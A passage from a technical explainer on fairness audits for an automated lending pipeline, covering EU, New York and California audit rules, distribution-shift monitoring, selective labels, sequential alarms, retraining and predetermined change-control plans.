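A careful lender could reasonably read this as covering its search, since the search is how it developed the system. But the list doesn't mention rejected configurations, the search space, random seeds or a stopping rule, so a lender might document only the selected pipeline and argue that it had complied. Smaller companies may also use a simplified form.

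Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. That would let a loan officer step in on a decision, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the search that produced the system.

Regulators get more access than most private auditors. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can obtain the full documentation and the training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary for their work. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. For a regulated bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. The supervisor could use the data to run a new search for fairer pipelines, but it couldn't recover a log the bank never kept.

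The July amendment also makes outside audits harder. It lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But they may not give other parties access to data processed on this basis, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later auditor may have every prediction but no group labels to calculate a gap between groups. The lender should therefore calculate a wide range of group results while it still lawfully holds the data, and keep those totals in the record.

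New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion, so it wouldn't apply to the lender's loans. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen people have needed a yearly independent bias audit (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). They must also publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups or scores them highly. An auditor can calculate these rates from past results without seeing the model or the search that produced it, and a hiring tool that behaved like configuration 173 would get a perfect result.

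Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations in a review of 32 companies, while the city's own agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the agency has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

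California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decisions that apply from January 2027. Businesses that use automated software for significant decisions, including lending and hiring, must tell people beforehand and explain on request how the software reached a decision. In many cases they must also let people opt out. Much of a lender's data is exempt because a federal financial privacy law already covers it. These duties apply to the system in use and don't require a log of the other pipelines the search considered.

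California also passed two laws on independent auditors in September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes one of them, SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, as a voluntary framework for organisations that assess AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade group opposed both laws, arguing that separate state rules could add to a patchwork while national and international standards were still developing.

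The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It requires the state to set up a public register by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work and must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years.

The law doesn't require the audited company to keep a search record, but the auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access. If the lender's search falls within the audit's scope and the lender can't produce the log, the auditor will have to report this.

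## Monitoring the deployed pipeline and repeating the search

A certificate describes the population that the calibration data came from. Even a correct certificate can become irrelevant after deployment if the applicants change, if the link between their details and their repayment changes, or as the pipeline's own decisions begin to determine which outcomes the lender sees.

### When the mix of applicants changes

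The lender's error limits for the majority and the minority give some protection if the mix of the two groups changes. If the pipeline is wrong about at most 20% of each group, it is wrong about at most 20% of any mixture of the two. But applicants also differ in ways that the limits don't cover.

Suppose the pipeline is wrong about 15% of applicants with a recorded income and 35% of those without one. At certification, 10% of applicants had no recorded income. The lender then starts taking applications through an app for self-employed drivers, and the share of applicants with no recorded income rises.

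| Share with no recorded income | Error among them | Error among the rest | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 15% | 17% |
| 25% | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| 30% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

The pipeline is as accurate as before in each group, but it breaks the overall limit once the share passes 25%. The lender can calculate this threshold before deployment and check the share every day, because the share doesn't depend on outcomes.

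### When repayment changes

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a different change, in which the share of people who repay changes within each group but the characteristics of repayers and defaulters stay the same. The pipeline therefore approves the same shares of repayers and defaulters in each group as before, so if it met equalized odds, it still does. It can lose demographic parity, however, because each group's overall approval rate also depends on the share of its members who repay. If 75% of each group repays and the pipeline approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, it approves 72.5% of both groups. If a factory closure then cuts the minority's repayment rate to 60%, the pipeline approves only 62% of the minority, a gap of 10.5 points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that no informative pipeline with fixed thresholds can satisfy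 demographic parity both before and after such a change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other.

They also offer a repair that estimates the new repayment rates from the applications alone, without new outcomes, and resets each group's threshold. This requires that the lender know each applicant's group when it decides, and that applications from repayers and from defaulters each look the same as they did before.

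That second condition fails if the same details start to predict a different chance of default. When interest rates rise, for example, a person with the same income and debt may be more likely to default. Either fairness measure could then change. The applications may look the same as before, so the lender needs data on who defaulted to detect the problem.

### When the pipeline decides which outcomes anyone sees

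The lender's original file had no outcomes for refused applicants, a problem known as selective labels, and the deployed pipeline keeps adding to this gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically mismeasure a credit model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

A lender's pipeline might screen 1,000 applicants, of whom 750 would repay. If it refuses 100 of those 750 and approves 70 applicants who will default, it is wrong about 17% of all applicants. The lender sees only the outcomes of the 720 loans it made, of which 70, or 9.7%, default. If the pipeline begins to refuse another 60 applicants who would repay, its true error rate rises to 23%, but the default rate the lender sees rises only to 10.6%.

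Equal opportunity is even harder to monitor. Everyone with a known outcome got a loan, so the approval rate among known repayers is 100% in every group, whatever the pipeline does. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on outcomes. For other measures, the paper uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes. However, a model trained only on approved loans may be wrong about the same people as the pipeline.

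After deployment, the lender can continue the random approvals suggested earlier for certification. If it receives 1,000 applications a month and approves a random 5% of the people it would otherwise refuse, it will make about 168 such loans a year. It counts each one as 20 people because it approves only one in 20. This is enough to estimate the overall error to within about two percentage points, but only about 17 of the loans would go to the minority, too few for a useful estimate of the error for that group.

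### What the lender can track before loans end

If loans last a year, the lender has to rely on weaker evidence at first. It can work through the following checks as information arrives:

1. Each day, confirm that the deployed files match the certified ones and that every column still arrives in the expected form.
2. Each week, compare the mix of applicants with the calibration data, including the share with missing values.
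3. Each week, compare the pipeline's scores and approval rates in each group with those at certification.
4. Each month, count early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments.
5. As loans end, add their outcomes to a formal test, along with those of the random approvals.

A change in the first four checks may be harmless. A model that separates two classes well can keep doing so after a large change in its inputs. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should depend on whether the model's errors have increased, because needless alarms cause delays and expensive retraining.

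*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to detect harm before any outcomes are known. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such methods rely on hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model and typically need a lot of data. The lender should treat early signs as a reason to investigate, and use the outcomes to decide whether harm has occurred.

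### Checking continuously without extra false alarms

An ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is safe to run once, but if the lender ran it on each month's new outcomes for three years, it would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with bounds that hold at every moment at once. Their method works as follows:

1. Use the calibration data to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the error at certification.
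2. After each new outcome or batch of outcomes, calculate a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the lender will tolerate.

If the true increase never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, however often the lender checks. This guarantee holds even if the population keeps drifting and outcomes arrive late. The lender can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit.

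The average since deployment can hide a recent problem. If the default rate is 10% for two years and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another year to pass 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that keeps starting new tests and raises an alarm if any test detects a problem. This makes false alarms inevitable in the long run. If the lender starts a new test each quarter, each with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect at most about one false alarm every five years.

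### How long a small group takes

Suppose the lender wants an alarm if more than 15% of approved loans in a group default, a rate it can observe in full. It can use the same kind of bet as adaptive learn-then-test, but bet that the group's default rate is above 15%. To detect a default rate of 20%, the best bet multiplies the stake by 1.33 for each default and by 0.94 for each repaid loan. The lender starts with a stake of 1 and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the true rate is 15% or less, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

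The table shows the typical wait if the lender approves 72 minority and 648 majority applicants a month.

| True default rate | Finished loans needed | Wait for the minority | Wait for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 890 | 12 months | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 330 | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 25% | 90 | 5 weeks | 4 days |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the lender chose the best bet for each rate without knowing that rate. They also leave out the year before the first loans end. At a 20% default rate, the lender would have made about 1,200 loans to the minority before the alarm. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) argues, without a full proof, that in a related learning problem the bottleneck is the group with the worst combination of small size and long delays.

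Zhang and colleagues shorten the wait by monitoring with the method described earlier, which uses a few known outcomes to correct predicted ones. Suppose a second model predicts the outcomes of 5,000 recent applicants, and judged by those predictions, the pipeline is wrong for 14% of them. For 200 applicants with known outcomes, the pipeline's actual error rate is 19%, but the rate calculated from the second model's predictions is 13%. The lender adds the six-point difference to the 14% and estimates an error rate of 20%. The correction removes the bias however poor the second model is, but the 200 must be a random sample of current applicants. Approved borrowers are not a random sample, so the lender would again need its random approvals.

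Some monitors pair each decision with an outcome that arrives much later. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, built one for equalized odds and ran it on past records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The monitor raised an alert early in the records, whereas journalists found the bias only in a later investigation, but an alert can't undo the decisions made before it.

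When a group is small, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that there is no disparity. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that a clean result may mean that there is no disparity, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small for a disparity to show. They also used simulated medical data to test CUSUM, an older method that adds up deviations and raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold. Missed changes and false alarms depended far more on which random set of patients they drew than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set didn't work reliably on another. The lender should accompany every "no alarm" with the smallest change it could have detected.

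### Guarantees that cover a stated change

Because monitoring is slow, it helps to certify the pipeline for likely changes in advance. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Shifty algorithms for this purpose. The user states how common each group may become, and the algorithm guarantees, with a stated chance of error, that a fairness limit will still hold. It doesn't need data from the future population, but it assumes that the mix of people within each group stays the same.

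The lender can apply the same idea to its calibration test. If it expects between 5% and 30% of applicants to have no recorded income, the worst case is 30%, because error rises steadily with that share. To match the worst case, the lender counts each such applicant three times and each of the others 0.78 times. The measured error rises from 17% to 21%, and the pipeline fails the test before it can do any harm. The weighting also makes the test less precise, because one mistake can now count three times. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for one candidate on 8,000 cases grows from 1.4 points to 4.1.

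*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) covers changes that Shifty leaves out. It bounds the worst fairness gap over every population within a chosen distance of the data, where distance measures how much people's features would have to change. The bound could cover a general rise in incomes, but it doesn't cover a change in the mix of groups or the repayment rate, because the definition keeps the share of each combination of group and outcome fixed.

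*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) examines changes in the mix of groups. If a pipeline approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from 0% to 100% of applicants. An ordinary demographic parity limit reduces this variation, but the overall rate can still settle at an unwanted level. The paper's method, STABLE, also keeps the rate near a target across a range of mixes by combining models trained on differently weighted data.

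STABLE, trained on incomes in California and tested on 11 other states, kept its rate of positive predictions closer to the target than any other method in the comparison. The rate still varied somewhat, because the states differed in more than their racial mix. On the Adult data, enforcing demographic parity with STABLE reduced accuracy more than other methods did. A lender might also not want a constant approval rate if its new applicants are less likely to repay.

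All these guarantees depend on someone correctly specifying how the data might change. A pipeline certified for any mix of majority and minority applicants would still have failed when the self-employed drivers started applying.

### Retraining is a new search

Many teams respond to change by retraining automatically, for example every quarter. The old certificate doesn't cover the retrained model, even if the software only refits the old configuration instead of searching again.

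The new search also uses privacy budget. With random stopping, one search had a total $\varepsilon$ of 1.5. If the lender searches every quarter and uses the last two years of applications, each applicant takes part in eight searches. Simple addition gives an $\varepsilon$ of 12, which allows one person's data to make an outcome about 160,000 times as likely. Using each application in only one search would keep $\varepsilon$ at 1.5, but each search would have an eighth of the data.

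Fresh calibration data are a tighter constraint. At 72 approved loans a month, the lender needs 11 months to make 800 new minority loans and another year to see the last of them end, so it can't properly certify a new pipeline for the minority every quarter. Repeated testing also raises the risk of passing a pipeline that breaks a limit. If 12 retrained pipelines all broke a limit, independent tests at 5% could have a 46% chance of passing at least one. The lender can allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, which keeps the total below 5% but makes each successive test harder to pass. The margin for one candidate on 800 people rises from 4.8 points in the first test to 6.0 in the fourth.

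Retraining can also make the pipeline's mistakes permanent. If the pipeline wrongly refuses most people with no recorded income, few of them appear in the next training file, so the new search has little evidence to correct the mistake.

Finally, a new search can combine steps that the last auditor never saw together. In the earlier example, if a routine retraining dropped the flag for missing incomes, the minority's error would rise by ten points, but the update would still pass an automatic check of overall error.

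### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a model for deciding which updates need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe:

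- the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

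These plans don't apply to loans, but the lender could write one and have its auditor approve it:

| Change | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|
| Refit the certified configuration on newer data | Allowed after a fresh calibration test of every group limit |
| Move the approval threshold within a stated range | Allowed after the same test |
| Search again within the certified search space | Allowed only if the plan names the steps that must stay, such as the flag |
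| Add a column or a new type of model | New audit |
| Change the target or serve a new kind of applicant | New audit |

A repeated search is hard to fit into such a plan. A plan that accepts whatever pipeline the search returns doesn't describe the modification, so nobody can assess the change's impact in advance. The lender has to narrow the search space until an auditor can say what the possible results have in common. An agent that can write any code would need a new audit after each search.

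### When to alert, fall back or stop

The lender should set its rules before deployment, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. It should also name a person with the authority to switch the pipeline off.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The share with no recorded income passes 20%, five points before the overall limit breaks | Alert a person |
| A group has had no verdict after 18 months | Alert a person, who decides whether to collect more outcomes |
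| Approval rates jump right after an update | Fall back to the previous pipeline |
| A column stops arriving or changes its meaning | Fall back to a pipeline that doesn't use it, or stop |
| The sequential test raises an alarm for any group | Stop automatic decisions for all applicants unless an older pipeline passes on recent data |
| No available pipeline meets the limits | Stop, and have people decide |

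Falling back to the older pipeline works when an update caused the problem. If the applicants changed, the older pipeline may do worse than the new one. The lender can prepare by running both pipelines on every application, without acting on the older one's decisions. The lender then knows the older pipeline's approval rates, and the random approvals provide some evidence about people whom only the older pipeline would have accepted.

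Stopping the pipeline is also risky, because the loan officers who replace it may be slower, less accurate or less fair. The lender should measure the officers' error on the same groups in advance, and keep enough trained staff to handle 1,000 applications a month.
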